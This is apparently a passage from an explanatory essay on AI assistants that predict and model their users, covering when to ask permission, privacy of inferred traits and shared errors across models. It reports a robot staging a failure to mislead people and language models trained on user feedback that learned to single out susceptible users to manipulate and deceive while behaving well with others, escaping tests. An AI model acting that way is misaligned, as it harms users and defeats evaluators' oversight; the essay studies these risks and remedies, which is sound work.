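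People also give wrong answers. If one answer in ten is wrong, the expected loss from asking is 1 + 0.1 × 5, or 1.5, and the threshold for booking without asking drops to 70 per cent. Frequent questions may make this worse, because the person may start to approve requests without reading them. She can reduce the number of questions by giving standing permission for some actions, such as any change to her own flights that costs under $50. But the broader the permission, the more the assistant again relies on its prediction of what she would accept.

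### Steering the user

An assistant with a user model that predicts how people react to its actions can also use that model to change their reactions. Zhang and Soh's robot fumbled a pair of scissors on purpose so that people would not trust it with a knife, although nobody had told it to mislead them.

Influence of this kind can serve the user. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) argues that a robot should influence people's trust until it matches what the robot can do. The paper introduced the trust-based planner that Zhang and Soh later compared with theirs. In experiments with 201 people online and 20 with a real robot, people intervened significantly less often when the robot took their trust into account in its planning. The robot in these experiments always succeeded, so every intervention was unnecessary. If an assistant sometimes makes mistakes, fewer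 interventions may only mean that users catch fewer of those mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest defining manipulation, or overriding a person's preferences, as pushing her into situations where she acts very badly by her own standards. The fumbled scissors probably wouldn't count as manipulation under this definition, since people who then refused the knife avoided a large loss. The definition evidently doesn't cover every deception that people might object to. Applying it also requires knowing what the person really wants, which, by their theorem, can't be inferred from behaviour alone.

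The choice of reward can create an incentive to steer people even if nobody intends it. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding one kind of Minecraft assistant only for the blocks it placed, instead of for its joint progress with the builder. They warn that such an assistant might learn to stop the builder from acting so that it could place the blocks itself, but they do not report that this happened.

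A designer could stop the planner from counting changes in the user's beliefs as a benefit of its actions. That would rule out the fumbled scissors, but it would also rule out starting with the plastic bottles so that a nervous person can see how the robot works. A narrower rule would allow the robot to influence people only through true information. Under that rule, it could have told participants that it drops knives. Zhang and Soh's experiment had no such condition, so it can't show whether telling them would have worked as well as the staged failure.

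### Learning to please the wrong user

An assistant trained with a mistaken model of the user can keep acting on the mistake after training. Suh and colleagues trained a writing assistant with a language model playing the user, and the assistant learned to satisfy the simulated user but not real people.

Some simulated users are too easy to deceive, and so are some real ones. In 2025 Marcus Williams and colleagues trained language models to get positive feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2 per cent of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with everyone else. Further safety training, or filtering the training data with another language model, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

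This makes the most natural remedy, testing the assistant with real people, less effective. If 2 per cent of users are susceptible, a test with 50 people has a 36 per cent chance of including none of them. Even if one took part, their rating would hardly change the average, and it might well be high. Testers therefore need to examine what the assistant did as well as how people rated it, and to recruit people who are likely to be susceptible.

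Another remedy is to reward the assistant for achieving the user's goal instead of for gaining her approval. Laidlaw and colleagues propose training chatbots with one language model playing the user and a second, which can read the user's written task, judging whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would then get no reward for fooling the simulated user. For a coding assistant, tests that the user can't see could serve as the judge, which would reward the assistant for finding faults she hadn't noticed. Laidlaw and colleagues also expect such training to encourage clarifying questions, which current methods discourage by rewarding each response separately.

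The proposal is untested for chatbots, and it depends on the written task. A traveller who asks for help with a trip has no hidden document listing everything she wants. A judge built on a similar language model may also share the simulated user's mistaken idea of what people find helpful.

### What a user model gives away

To book flights well, an assistant needs to know how much more a later flight is worth to the traveller. If it is worth $100 more to her and costs $60 more, she gains $40 by taking it. An airline that knew what it was worth to her could charge $99 more instead and keep $39 of that gain.

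The example is hypothetical, but it relies on two real abilities. Programs can infer facts about users from their screens and conversations, and assistants in Goel and Gurevych's tests often passed on private information while doing ordinary tasks. Inferred traits are harder to protect than a file or a calendar entry. The traveller never disclosed her valuation, so she has had no occasion to say who may see it. The assistant may also reveal it through its actions. If it accepts every price difference up to $95 and declines anything over $105, a seller can infer that her valuation lies between those figures.

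An assistant can harm a user by getting one of her traits wrong. If Chen and colleagues' chatbot wrongly inferred that a user had a low socioeconomic status, it might tell her that there are no direct flights to Hawaii, and she couldn't know why without seeing its profile of her.

A profile that the user can inspect and correct addresses some of this. If it contained the line "prefers the 6:00 flight when it saves $60", the traveller could delete it in a few seconds, which is easier than fixing a wrong booking. But she has to look at the profile first, and she can't correct a false belief she doesn't know she has. If the profile comes from inside a language model, changing one entry may also alter others, as Holmov and colleagues found. A readable profile is also useful to anyone else who gets hold of it, including an employer or a thief.

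Keeping less information reduces that risk, but it also leaves the assistant with less to base its choices on. The assistant could use the valuation while it compares flights and delete it afterwards, but it would then have to ask for it or infer it again for the next trip.

### Many assistants with the same mistake

Human travel agents misjudge their customers in different ways, so their mistakes partly cancel out across a market. Assistants built on the same language model may all make the same mistake. If every assistant assumed a β of 0.05 when travellers' real β was 0.01, all of them would book the 6:00 flight again for everyone who had picked it once, although in the example only 59 per cent of those people would want it.

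The airline would see strong demand for early flights and might add more. The bookings would also enter the records that developers use to train the next user model. In those records, travellers who had chosen the early flight once would appear to choose it every time. A model fitted to them would therefore represent people as very consistent, with a β even higher than the one that caused the mistake.

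This feedback loop is a prediction from the example, and none of the studies described here observed one. The evidence that models share errors is more direct. In the study of American norms, the correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.29 and 0.60. Averaging the answers of four models with equally large, independent errors removes 75 per cent of the error variance. If the errors correlate at 0.29, averaging removes 53 per cent, and at 0.60 it removes only 30 per cent.

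Developers can weaken this feedback loop by marking which bookings an assistant made and leaving them out of the training data, or by training only on bookings the traveller explicitly confirmed. The traveller's own choices and corrections are the best source of independent information, because they don't come from a language model. But she makes only a few trips a year, so she provides little of it. She may also put up with a six o'clock flight without complaining, so an assistant should not treat her silence as confirmation that its prediction was correct.
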